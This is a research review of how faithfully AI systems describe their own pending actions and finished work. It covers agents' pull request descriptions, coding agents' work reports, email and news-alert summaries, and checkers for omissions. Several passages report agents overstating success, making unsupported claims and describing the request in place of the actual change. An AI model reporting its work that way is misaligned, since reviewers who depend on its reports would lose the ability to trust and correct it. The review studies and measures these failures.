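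Reviewers often give no reason for rejecting a pull request. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, including some by people, and found no stated reason in 67.9%. For Copilot's pull requests, the share was 80.7%. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), which covers files that configure servers and networks, found no stated reason for 75.4% of rejected pull requests by agents whose involvement was disclosed. Some reviewers do notice when a pull request doesn't match its description. Abujadallah and colleagues quote one comment that reads "this PR is not doing what it says", but they placed only 17 of their 306 rejected fixes in the category it illustrates, incorrect or incomplete fixes.

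*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review and only 16% had one from a person. A developer may still have read the change elsewhere, for example in the agent's own app. But Haque and colleagues found that the median Codex pull request closed within about two minutes of opening, which leaves little time to compare a description with a diff on GitHub. Flagged pull requests also received slightly fewer comments than the others, although a reviewer who spotted a false claim might be expected to point it out.

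Merge times are also weak evidence. Flagged pull requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 for the rest. But the study's breakdown by agent covers only 112 of the 115 flagged merges, which averaged about 34 hours. The other three must have averaged about 36 days, and they account for more than half of the gap. Gong and colleagues write of "around 40 hours" wasted per pull request, but this is elapsed time, and a pull request can spend most of that time waiting for someone to open it.

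### Agents compared with people

Gong and colleagues didn't score any pull requests written by people, so it's unclear whether 1.7% is high. Pham and Ghaleb (2026) compared agents' pull requests with people's in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, but used other measures. Their dataset had 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people, and they measured text quality on samples of 647 and 571.

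The researchers turned each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. For commit messages, they had a small model write its own message from the diff and compared it with the original. For pull requests, they compared the description with the commit messages.

| Measure (median) | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commit message compared with a model's message for the same diff | 0.72 | 0.68 |
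| GPT-4o's rating of the commit message, out of 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Pull request description compared with its commit messages | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents are better at describing single commits and people are better at summarizing a whole pull request. The second difference is statistically significant but tiny. It also comes from comparing descriptions with commit messages rather than with the code, so the two will match very well if an agent makes the same false claim in both. Embeddings also barely change when a digit is wrong or a "not" is missing. The study shows that agents and people write similar summaries of their commits, but not which of them gets more facts wrong.

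In Pham and Ghaleb's data, 76.8% of agents' pull requests were merged, compared with 82.8% of people's. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 Claude Code pull requests with 567 by the same developers in the same projects, and found merge rates of 83.8% for Claude Code's and 91.0% for the developers' own. Rejections mostly had to do with the project, such as a preference for another solution, so the lower rate is weak evidence about the descriptions.

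Duma and colleagues compared pull requests by agents and by people in projects that had both. In each group, about 30% had a recorded review by a person. About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a test, compared with under 2% of their comments on people's pull requests.

Agents and people also offer different evidence in their descriptions. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026), they mentioned some check of their speed improvements about equally often, in 82.3% of agents' pull requests and 80.6% of people's. But among the pull requests that gave evidence, agents relied mainly on reasoning about the code in 51.4%, compared with 39.3% for people, who ran benchmarks more often. A claim such as "makes the search faster" may therefore be a prediction, though a reviewer would probably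 read it as a measurement.

### Later evidence from agents' work reports

No newer study seems to have repeated the pull request analysis on the agents of late 2026. The closest is *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, by Yang, He and colleagues (2026), which examines how agents report their work to developers in conversation. One researcher compared the claims in 435 randomly sampled reports with records of the agent's actions, and another verified the labels. Of the reports, 37.2% contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 13.1% contained three or more. The published results for the study's automatic detector imply that about 484 of 2,356 claims, or 21%, were unfaithful.

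The two studies used different measures, so their results don't show that agents became twenty times less honest in a year. Yang and colleagues counted a report as unfaithful if a single claim failed, while Gong and colleagues looked for descriptions that were wrong overall. Work reports also include claims that can't be checked against a diff, such as whether a server is running the new version. A claim could also count as unfaithful because it went further than the evidence, even if it later turned out to be true.

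Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated success and only 3.2% gave wrong quantities. One agent, for example, added four files to a list of six and reported a total of 14. Users may challenge a broken feature more often than a wrong count, so the 3.2% could understate how common such errors are.

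Many of the overstated successes, amounting to 20.9% of all 339 claims, described behavior under a condition that the code didn't handle. One agent reported that a function "filters out" certain saved sessions before showing a list. The agent had written the filter, and its tests passed. But under one condition, an earlier line ended the search before the program had collected the sessions to exclude, so the filter did nothing. A score based on length, file types and task type wouldn't detect this error, and a reviewer would have to follow the code through both cases to find it.

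## Email summaries: annotated threads, product tests and reported failures

There is much less evidence on email summaries than on summaries of GitHub pull requests, because mailboxes are private. The evidence consists of one academic dataset built from a defunct company's mail, two product tests by publicity firms, several government trials that mostly asked staff how they liked an assistant, and a well-known failure of Apple's news alerts.

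### What early models got wrong in email threads

In *EmailSum*, Zhang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers write two summaries of each of 2,549 work email threads, one under 30 words and one under 100. The threads had three to ten emails each and averaged 233 words. The researchers trained versions of T5, an early language model, on most of these summaries and then had people rate the models' summaries of 100 threads.

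On a five-point scale, raters gave the short summaries an average of 3.89 for covering the main points and 4.04 for faithfulness, and they gave the long ones slightly higher averages. But two errors recurred in the sentences they marked as faulty.

The model often missed the sender's intent. In one thread, Om sent colleagues the minutes of a meeting, which began with Nihar's remark that the team had spent three weeks redefining a language. The model wrote that Om "tells Nihar that he spent 3 weeks redefining the language", focusing on one detail and omitting that Om was circulating minutes.

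The same sentence also shows the second error, confusing sender and receiver, because Nihar made the remark. In another thread, Diana confirmed that an installer contained two fixes, but the model wrote that Nilesh told Diana this. Both summaries scored 3.3 for faithfulness, above the middle of the scale, so a set of summaries with an average rating of 4 could still include quite a few swapped names.

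The model also relied on the first sentence of each email. Zhang and colleagues measured how many words the summaries shared with the subject line and these first sentences. On a scale of 0 to 100, the overlap was 27 for short summaries written by people, 37 for the basic version of T5 and 39 for a version with extra training. But the models copied more than people did from every part of the thread, which probably explains much of the difference.

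Even the human summaries would describe an action poorly. In the paper's sample thread, Susan asks to move a lunch from Tuesday to Wednesday, but neither human summary gives the new day. The short one has Susan offering "to change the date". The crowdworkers had instructions to focus on concerns, decisions and consensus and not to get stuck on technical details. A model trained on their summaries will learn to leave out the same kinds of details.

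Nobody seems to have repeated this test on email threads with recent models. Newer models still attribute statements to the wrong speaker when they summarize conversations, but it is unknown how often they do this in email or how often they miss a sender's purpose. Recent tests cover only the tendency to favor the beginning of a message, and they come from companies with a commercial interest.

### 628 summaries from Gmail, Outlook and Apple Mail

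BuzzStream sells software for outreach, mostly emailing journalists and website owners in the hope of coverage. Its *AI-Generated Email Summaries* describes a test it ran with Aira, a public relations agency, in March and April 2026. For each of 13 publicity campaigns, they wrote 4 to 11 versions of the pitch email, changing one element at a time, such as the subject line, the bullet points or a table. They sent every version to two addresses at each of the three email providers and recorded the summaries. Claude did part of the analysis, and people reviewed the summaries for misrepresentations.

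The 628 summaries cover only 13 pitches, in about 105 versions with six summaries each. A figure that is easy to garble in one pitch could therefore cause errors in dozens of summaries.

| | Gmail | Apple Mail | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 28.8 words | In between | 156.5 words |
| Keyword matches from the first half of the email | 87.1% | 82.5% | 65.4% |
| Summaries that misrepresented something | 11% | 33% | 30% |

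BuzzStream overstates these results in its headline findings. It reports that all three platforms take 82–87% of their content from the first half of the email, but this isn't true of Outlook. It also reports that AI misrepresents data about one time in three "across all platforms", though Gmail's rate is lower. If each provider supplied the same number of summaries, the overall rate would be about one in four.

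BuzzStream also doesn't report how much of a human summary would come from the first half of a pitch, or what share of the keywords were there to begin with. A careful person would also draw mostly on the first half, because a pitch usually starts with the story and ends with background and contact details. The results for bullet points are slightly more informative. Gmail's summaries included the first bullet 69% of the time and each of the next three only 15–33% of the time. But people writing pitches tend to put their best bullet first, and the other two products' summaries showed no such pattern.

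BuzzStream gives two examples of misrepresentation. In one, an expert advised keeping an electric car "as charged as possible", but the summary recommended charging it to 40–80%. In the other, Apple's summary said three English towns ranked worst in an index because they had few specialist clinics and below-average access to doctors. The email gave their ranking but not that reason. BuzzStream doesn't publish its rules for what counts as misrepresentation, and a stricter or looser reader could easily have found a different rate.

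Gmail's low rate is partly due to its short summaries. Dividing each rate by the average summary length gives 0.38 percentage points per word for Gmail and 0.19 for Outlook, so Outlook's misrepresentation rate per word was about half of Gmail's. But Gmail's brevity also leads to omissions. One pitch was 823 words long, and a summary of about 29 words has to leave out nearly all of it.

The products left out some information that would be essential on an approval screen. Apple's summaries used information from tables in 19% of cases, and Outlook's in about half. Gmail and Apple ignored attachments, while Outlook's summaries usually mentioned an attachment but not its contents. Dana's revised quote is an attachment, and if the agent had attached an old version, summaries from these products would probably not reveal the mistake.

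In about 5% of cases, Outlook's summary also contained data that weren't in the email. Aira's staff suspect that Copilot, the Microsoft assistant that writes the summaries, searched the web or followed a link in the pitch, but they haven't tested this. The added data could well be correct, but judged against the email alone, they count as fabrications.

### Moving a paragraph to the top

A better way to test for position bias is to move a paragraph and check whether the summary changes. North Coast Communications, a consultancy that advises organizations on their messages, did this with Apple Mail. Its press release, published by MarTech Series as *Study Finds Apple's AI Email Summaries Can Alter Message Emphasis*, describes 60 tests on two iPhones. The researchers emailed themselves the Gettysburg Address, the Magna Carta, an essay from the Federalist Papers and a US State Department press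 release. They sent each text three times in each of five forms: unchanged, reordered, shortened, with headings added, and with the first sentence changed or deleted.

The company's president, Silverman, says in *AI email summaries are rewriting your message* that the summary reflected the promoted paragraph in 75% of tests, even when that paragraph wasn't the main point of the text. Changing the first sentence altered the summary significantly in 4 of 12 tests. Adding headings did so half the time, and some headings appeared word for word in the summary. In 7 of 12 tests, summaries of the shortened emails lacked important context, although the researchers had tried to cut only immaterial words.

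According to the press release, reordering the email changed what the summary showed in 10 of 12 tests, whereas 75% would be 9 of 12. Both figures could be right if one summary changed without including the paragraph that had been moved up. A more serious problem is that Apple's summaries also varied when the email stayed the same, so some of the changes after reordering may have been due to chance. Silverman calls the summaries of identical emails "considerably different", but according to the press release most of them were stable.

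Chance is a less likely explanation when the summary picks up the very paragraph that the researchers moved. This is reasonable evidence that position itself matters, at least in this version of Apple Mail. It is unclear how much it matters in ordinary email, because the test used only four texts and three of them are famous. According to the press release, the tool sometimes seemed to recognize a text and summarize it from prior knowledge instead of from the email.

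Summaries can vary between runs without being wrong. For the Federalist essay, one summary began with what the Constitution does and another with how a government should be designed, and both are fair accounts. BuzzStream saw larger differences in Outlook, where two recipients of the same pitch got summaries of 290 and 87 words. Shorter summaries leave out more, so two people approving the same action could see different facts about it. A developer who tests a description once also learns little about what the next reviewer will see.

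Neither product test could reveal whether today's products confuse sender and receiver. A pitch or a famous speech has one author and no replies.

### What government trials measured

Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports on a three-month trial in which 20,000 UK government employees had Copilot. Of the 7,115 people who answered the survey, 33% used it daily in Outlook. Respondents estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day across all their work. One participant said Copilot made sure they picked up "all the action points in email chains". They could confirm this only by reading the chains themselves, which a summary is supposed to make unnecessary.

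The Department for Business and Trade, which took part in that trial, published more detail in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For a week, 300 staff kept diaries and recorded 1,424 uses of Copilot, including 153 in which it summarized emails or other written messages. Users were satisfied with at least 74% of these summaries. They estimated that each one saved 36 minutes on average, but the department reduced this to 12 minutes after adjusting for summaries that nobody used and tasks that people did only because they had Copilot.

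The diaries also included a question about whether people had come across false or misleading information presented as fact at any time during the pilot. Of the respondents, 22% had, 43% hadn't, and most of the rest were unsure or skipped the question. The question covered every kind of task, from slides to data analysis, so the 22% isn't a rate for email. It is also a share of people rather than summaries, and includes only people who noticed an error.

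The department did measure accuracy directly in a few observed tasks, which an analyst marked without knowing who had used Copilot. When summarizing reports, people with Copilot scored 4 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 2.5 for people without it, and took less than a third of the time. But only 11 sessions covered all four tasks, and the email task was writing an email, not summarizing one. The same method would work well for email threads if the marker had a list of the requests and deadlines in each thread.

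*UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*, by Smith, reports findings on efficiency, job satisfaction and "perceived work quality" from a trial with 3,549 participants at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for checking a summary against its source, because a reader who hasn't opened the email can't tell that the summary omits its last paragraph. Even with the thread in front of them, raters gave decent marks to T5 summaries that swapped names.

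### Apple's false news alerts

iPhones can also condense several notifications from one app into a single alert. In December 2024, within days of the feature's UK launch, an alert under the BBC's name included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was in custody accused of murdering the chief executive of a US health insurer, had not shot himself. The alert's other two items, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. Checking either of them would have given a reader more reason to trust the false one.

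The article also covers a November alert that read "Netanyahu arrested". The New York Times story behind it was about the International Criminal Court issuing an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The BBC couldn't independently verify the screenshot of the alert. City AM's *Apple to fix AI tools after being accused of 'misleading' headlines* reports further errors in January. One alert said Luke Littler had won the world darts final, hours before the match began, and another falsely claimed that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

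The Netanyahu and Littler alerts both present events that hadn't happened yet as finished. The summaries of hospital calls contain the same error about drugs that a doctor had only considered.

Apple didn't respond to the BBC's complaint until January, when it promised an update to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that critics thought this inadequate, and that Apple then switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps in test versions of its next software. Apple began italicizing summaries for other apps so that people could tell them from the original notifications. Summaries in Apple Mail stayed on throughout, according to Knak's *Apple Intelligence and email*.

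News summaries returned with iOS 26 in 2025, this time only for users who chose them. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* describes a red warning on the setup screen that summarizing "may change the meaning of original headlines". iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* shows another notice on the screen that the feature will occasionally misrepresent a notification. These changes don't show whether the summaries became more accurate, and Apple's own guide to the feature gives no error rate.

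Cases like these show that a finished product from a large company can fail and what the failure looks like, but not how often it happens. Calculating the rate would require knowing how many alerts Apple's software produced and how many were wrong, and Apple hasn't disclosed even the number of user complaints. The cases that become public are also unusual. People share a false headline about a famous suspect, but they have little reason to share an alert that omits an important fact, because nothing about it looks odd.

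heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* found strange summaries again in the test version of iOS 26. If such reports stopped, that would be equally hard to interpret. The summaries might have improved, or people might no longer find the mistakes funny enough to post.

The model's size also limits how far the case applies to agents. Willison (2024), a software developer, understood that the alerts came from Apple's own 3-billion-parameter model, running on the phone. Most agents use far larger models, which fabricate less but still do so.

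### Received mail and unsent drafts

An inbox summary helps someone decide what to read, and a description of a draft helps someone decide what to send. Suppose Dana's email to Maria Lund were longer:

```
to:    maria.lund@norvik.example
cc:    tom.reyes@brightwell.example
body:  Hi Maria, here is the revised quote. The total is
       now €18,400.
       (two paragraphs about the new design)
       If you cancel before delivery, we will refund your
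       deposit in full. Best, Dana
```

"Dana has sent a revised quote for €18,400" would be a good summary for Maria because it tells her what the email is about, and she can open it for the rest. The equivalent for Dana, "Sends Maria a revised quote for €18,400", omits the copied recipient and a promise that could cost money. The promise is in the last line, where a model that gives more weight to the start of a message is most likely to miss it. Dana can't take the promise back once Maria has read it.

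Some errors, such as confusing sender and receiver, should be rarer in descriptions of drafts than in inbox summaries, because a draft is usually one message by one author and its fields state who will receive it. The risk returns when the draft is a reply and the description refers to the thread, as in "accepts the date that Maria proposed". If Dana had proposed the date and Maria had only asked about it, the description would repeat T5's mistake.

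Someone summarizing received mail has to work out what the sender wants, but an agent summarizing its own draft already has the user's instructions. It can therefore describe what the user asked for instead of what the draft says, much as Copilot's early pull requests took their titles from the user's prompt. If Dana asked for "a polite reminder" and the agent wrote a threat of legal action, the summary "Sends Maria a polite reminder" would match Dana's instruction but misdescribe the email.

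The product tests also provide little evidence about recipients, the email field most likely to cause harm. An inbox summary doesn't need to mention the sender and recipients, because mail programs display them next to the message, and neither BuzzStream nor North Coast checked whether it did. But on an approval screen that shows only a description, the user can't see the recipients unless the description names them.

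## Whether automatic checks catch omissions and fabrications

A program could check each description against the action record before a reviewer sees it. If a description failed the check, the software could ask the model for a new one or warn the reviewer. In tests, automatic checkers have been fairly good at detecting false statements and much worse at detecting omissions.

### How the checkers work

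Suppose a model describes the payment to Corvin Studios like this: "Pays Corvin Studios €2,540.00 on 15 March 2027. The bank can reverse the payment within 24 hours." The amount is wrong, the account and the dispute condition are missing, and the right to reverse the payment is fabricated.

An *entailment model* is a model, usually a small one, trained to judge whether one text follows from another. A checker built on one works in four steps:

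1. It splits the description into claims, such as "The amount is €2,540.00".
2. It gives the entailment model each claim together with the source.
3. The model returns the probability that the source supports the claim.
4. The checker flags every claim whose probability is below a set threshold.

This should catch the wrong amount and the invented reversal, but it can't catch the missing account or condition, because no claim mentions them. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) proposed an older method that has the same gap. It turns the summary into questions, such as "How much does the payment come to?", and has a model answer them from the source. An answer that doesn't match the summary suggests an error, but no question covers the missing condition, because the questions come from the summary.

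An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model that receives the source, the summary and instructions, and returns a verdict or a score. *HalluJudge* used such judges on code review comments. The judge looks for lines in the diff that support each claim, and classifies the whole comment as a hallucination if any claim is unsupported. One hallucinated comment warned of a database attack although the change contained no database query. The most elaborate prompt, which told the model to argue for and against the comment before deciding, achieved an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.82 for a plain prompt to the same model. That difference could be due to chance, because only 32 of the 143 test comments were hallucinated.

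*Field comparison* starts from a list of required fields. A model or a set of text patterns extracts the values from the description, and ordinary code converts them to a common format and compares them with the record:

| Required field | Action record | Description | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Corvin Studios | Corvin Studios | Match |
| Account | Ending 4471 | None | Missing |
| Amount | 2,450.00 EUR | €2,540.00 | Wrong |
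| Date | 15 March 2027 | 15 March 2027 | Match |
| Condition | Cancel if invoice 881 is disputed | None | Missing |

This check finds both omissions and the wrong amount. It misses the invented reversal because no field covers it, so the check must be used with an entailment model or a judge.

### Word overlap and the hotel summaries

More complex checkers aren't always better. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) compared several checkers on "highlights", short model-written texts that advertise a hotel on the travel site trivago. About 20 people checked each of 120 highlights for errors, and the researchers measured how closely each automatic score tracked the share of people who found one.

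| Method | Correlation with human judgment |
|---|---|
| Newer entailment model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 |
| Word overlap | 0.63 |
| Similarity of word meanings (BERTScore) | 0.57 |
| Similarity of overall meaning (LaBSE) | 0.12 |
| Older entailment model (DeBERTa) | 0.08 |

Word overlap measures how many of the highlight's words also appear in the hotel's own description. It beat most of the complex methods, but not the newer entailment model. The two entailment models performed so differently that a checker's type is a poor guide to how well it will work.

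Word overlap probably did well because a highlight that invents a river view uses words that the hotel's description doesn't contain. But many errors that matter in a summary of a pending action don't add new words. "Diana told Nilesh" and "Nilesh told Diana" contain the same words, and a summary that drops a "not" can still use only words from its source.

Schmidtová and colleagues also had LLM judges mark the exact words that were wrong in a larger set of highlights. Two groups of people marked 320 and 315 errors, while GPT-4o marked 556, often for nonsensical reasons. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, marked very few, but those were accurate. Telling the models to be more lenient made them mark more errors. The human marks were a poor standard, because only 24% of the crowdworkers passed the attention checks and 32 of a sample of 60 marks were not errors. The results therefore show that the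 judges disagree, but are weaker evidence of which one to trust.

### Why omissions are harder to find

An omission gives a checker no statement to look up in the source, so it must first decide what the summary should contain.

Models have struggled to find missing text even when they didn't have to judge what was important. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. On diffs from GitHub pull requests, the best model had an F1 score of only 40%. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter books instead of removing lines, all three models they tested on this version scored at least 86%. Lines from Harry Potter stand out in a code diff, so this comparison probably exaggerates how much harder it is to find omissions than insertions.

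Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deletions because of the *attention* mechanism, which connects each word to other relevant words in the input. Deleted text leaves no words to connect to. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. An ordinary file-comparison program would find every deleted line, but it can't check a summary for omissions because a summary rewords its source.

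### Judges on clinical notes

Researchers have studied omissions most closely in medicine, where leaving an allergy out of a note can harm a patient. Fox, Markham and colleagues (August 2026) ran the most detailed test of LLM judges in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They started with transcripts of medical consultations and accurate notes of them, then removed one fact from the note in 293 cases and added or altered one in 202.

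The researchers tested eight judge designs, which varied in whether the judge checked only accuracy or completeness too, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether the researchers asked it once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge rated a faulty note below the accurate version of the same note, with ties counted as half, so guessing would score 0.50. The designs scored 0.79–0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50–0.63 when it was an omission.

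Changing the instructions helped a little. One judge that the researchers already used in production had a line in its prompt saying that omissions are not errors. They compared three versions of that prompt:

| Prompt | Notes with an omission flagged | Accurate notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| As used in production | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| With the line about omissions deleted | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| With an instruction to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |

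Deleting the line didn't help. With the explicit instruction, the judge detected faulty notes nearly twice as often as it did with the line deleted, but it still missed three quarters of them and flagged one in eight accurate notes.

Splitting the task into small checks worked better:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to lose each one.
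3. A judge decides whether each fact is present in the note.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

Two automatic checks each missed more than 60% of the notes with an omission. One caught 24.6% of them and wrongly flagged only 2.7% of the accurate notes. The other, a single prompt that let the model reason and told it to list the facts and then check them, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

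The last step made a large difference because the lists averaged about 38 facts, so one missing fact barely changed a note's average score. In a smaller test set, using the same verdicts and the same false alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average score caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. A payment description that omits one of five required fields should likewise fail, even though it scores 80%.

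Checking a list of facts was also a poor way to find fabrications, since adding an invented sentence to a summary doesn't remove any of the listed facts from it. On added or altered content, the list-based score reached only 0.66, lower than the scores of all eight ordinary designs.

In the 57 cases where a removed fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, the critical-fact rule caught no omissions and the single prompt caught four. On 261 real notes from commercial products, both methods caught more omissions (52% for the rule and 85% for the prompt), but their false alarm rates rose to 22% and 44%. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because the reviewers could have missed omissions in the notes they passed.

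The main results come from one family of models, but a judge from Google's Gemini family was also much better at spotting additions than omissions. One of its designs did catch about 20% of omissions with less than 4% false alarms. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of medical chatbots' answers. Their AUC for telling complete answers from incomplete ones (0.50 is guessing) was 0.49–0.56 on one dataset and 0.50–0.66 on another. Some judges appeared to reach 0.85–0.93, but the labels used to test them came from the same scoring method.

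### Separating importance from coverage

A hospital record can run to hundreds of sentences, most of which don't belong in a summary. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a judge score each source sentence for importance and for whether the summary covered it. Their system flags sentences that seem important and missing. They used labeled examples to set the thresholds so that, on average, at most 15% of a document's true omissions would go unflagged.

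To meet that target, the system had to flag 26–72% of the source sentences, depending on the type of document. A summary is of little use to a reviewer who must reread 72% of the source. Checking for fabrications took much less work. To keep the share of documents with an unflagged fabrication at or below 15%, the judge had to flag 8–24% of the summary's sentences, while an entailment model had to flag 40–74%. The judge may have had an advantage because it was a smaller model from the same family as the GPT-5 model that supplied the labels.

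Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, a study from November 2026, learned importance from doctors' past decisions instead. They took 5,000 hospital stays and trained a model to predict which sentences of each record the doctor's own summary would reflect. For a new summary written by an AI system, this model selects the 100 most important source sentences, and a judge checks whether the summary covers each one:

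Possible omissions = the 100 most important source sentences ∩ the source sentences that the summary doesn't cover

∩ means that a sentence must be in both groups. Two doctors reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries. They also reviewed ten candidates per summary from a system that used a language model to judge importance as well as coverage.

| Flagged sentences confirmed as omissions | OmitEHR | Language model for both steps |
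|---|---|---|
| By at least one doctor | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| By both doctors | 28.4% | 6.8% |

Learning from past summaries clearly improved the flags, but the doctors often disagreed about which ones were right. Both doctors confirmed only 71 of the 141 OmitEHR candidates that at least one of them confirmed. The study doesn't show how many omissions the system missed, because finding them all would have required the doctors to read every record in full.

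A model trained on past summaries to judge what's important learns to ignore whatever their writers usually ignored. If people who describe payments rarely mention cancellation conditions, a model trained on their descriptions won't treat those conditions as important. Checking for omissions without judging their importance takes less work. Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025) did this for French texts in *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* by comparing embeddings of the source and the summary. But as Lin and colleagues point out, such a checker can't tell a trivial omission from a serious one.

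### Seven planted errors in commit messages

In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to rewrite accurate commit messages so that each contained one of seven kinds of error. The final dataset has 19,967 faulty messages and 32,160 accurate ones. Six open-weight models then judged whether each message matched its diff. The table shows the share of faulty messages that the three best models caught.

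| Planted error | Kimi-K2 | gpt-oss-20B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a change that doesn't exist | 94% | 96% | 84% |
| Names the wrong component | 92% | 88% | 77% |
| Names the wrong file | 91% | 90% | 79% |
| Leaves out a significant change | 85% | 81% | 73% |
| Names the wrong function | 82% | 83% | 66% |
| Gives the wrong operation, such as "add" for "remove" | 82% | 75% | 74% |
| Gives the wrong purpose | 67% | 52% | 50% |

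Wrong purposes were the hardest to catch, probably because a diff rarely shows why someone made a change. In one example, a programmer removed a debugging line to fix a bug, but the planted message gave the purpose as better monitoring. The model gpt-oss-20B accepted the false message with all four prompts the researchers tried, and a person who had only the diff might have accepted it too.

Models caught omitted changes 10 to 15 percentage points less often than invented ones, a far smaller gap than in the clinical notes. The diffs averaged only 36 lines, so a judge had few changes to keep track of. The omissions may also have been unusually obvious. Claude had to confirm that each faulty message differed in meaning from an accurate one, and only 176 of the 461 messages with an omission passed this check.

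The six models probably caught about 64% of faulty messages on average and wrongly flagged about 14% of accurate ones. Zhang and colleagues report that the models caught 86% of faulty messages and correctly passed 64% of accurate ones, but appear to have swapped the two figures. The average of Kimi-K2's seven detection rates, weighted by the number of messages of each type, is 85.1%, exactly the figure published as its score on accurate messages. The same calculation also reproduces the published accurate-message scores of other models.

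Asking the judges for more reasoning had mixed results. Step-by-step instructions raised Kimi-K2's detection rate from 85% to 92%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 17% to 22%.

### How many alarms are right

A checker's usefulness also depends on how common errors are. Suppose that 2% of descriptions are wrong, which is at the low end of the rough estimate for mismatched pull request descriptions. Suppose also that a checker flags 90% of the wrong ones (its *sensitivity*) and passes 95% of the correct ones (its *specificity*). For 10,000 descriptions, the results would be:

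| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Correct | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms (27%) are correct. The checker wrongly flags only 5% of correct descriptions, but there are 49 times as many of those as wrong ones. Catching every error would raise the share of correct alarms only to 29%, while increasing specificity from 95% to 99% would raise that share to 65%.

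For the same reason, checkers look better on a test set with many planted errors than they do in use. In the commit message test, 38% of the messages were faulty, and about 75% of Kimi-K2's alarms were correct. If only 2% had been faulty, about 9% of its alarms would have been correct at the same detection and false alarm rates. Overall accuracy can be just as misleading, as it was for the detectors that Liu and colleagues built. With 2% of messages faulty, a checker that never raised an alarm would still judge 98% of them correctly.

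A checker with many false alarms can still be useful. In the example, 2% of all descriptions contain errors, but only 0.2% of those that pass the checker do. If a flag only makes the software generate a new description, a false alarm adds a few seconds and perhaps a few cents. But if each flag interrupts a reviewer, three false alarms for every real error may be too many.

### Why a pending action is easier to check

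Every call to the payment tool uses the same set of arguments, so a developer can list the required fields in advance. The checker then doesn't have to determine which details are important, the hardest part of the clinical work. Ordinary code can compare amounts and account numbers exactly, and false alarms should be rare once it can handle different ways of writing a date or a sum.

This is an inference from how the checkers work. The notes that Fox and colleagues tested had no structured fields. The closest example so far is the auditing step for Ethereum transactions, which required the explanation to include every token transfer.

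A developer listing the fields that a description must include could easily forget the payment record's `cancel_if` field, because it may be empty in most payments. It is safer to require every field that has a value, except those on a short list of fields to ignore. If someone later adds a field to the payment tool, descriptions that omit it will then fail the check.

Extracting values from the description can also go wrong. A search for "Tom Reyes" would pass "Emails Maria Lund the quote for Tom Reyes's project", although the sentence doesn't say that Tom gets a copy. The checker has to confirm that the name appears in the right role. A system can avoid this problem by having the model write markers such as `{cc}`, which ordinary code replaces with values from the record. The model could still put a marker in the wrong place, but it couldn't alter the values.

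Free text has no fixed list of fields to check. A field comparison can confirm the recipients, subject and attachment of Dana's email, but it won't detect that the description omits a promise to refund the deposit. To catch that omission, a model has to read the body and identify which commitments matter, as the clinical systems do, though emails are usually much shorter than the texts those systems check.

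Similarly, a model would have to list the edits in each diff before a checker could look for them in the description of a code change. For the refund function, the check would work only if that model had listed the deleted permission lines.

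## Experiments with people who approve from a description

Even a good checker misses some faulty descriptions, and only the reviewer can then catch them. Several experiments have measured how people decide whether to approve an agent's actions or accept its work. Most varied how much people saw and how it was arranged, so they are more informative about omissions than about false statements.

### One request shown in four ways

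Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or refuse actions proposed by an agent that handled email, shared documents and purchasing. Each person decided on 12 requests, which makes 960 decisions in all. Six of the 12 were safe, and six would have broken a restriction that the user had set at the start. Each person used one of four interfaces:

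1. A short description of the action.
2. The exact arguments of the tool call as well.
3. The arguments, the user's original restriction, and a log of everything the agent had done so far, in order of time.
4. The same facts as in the third interface, organized around the consequence of the action.
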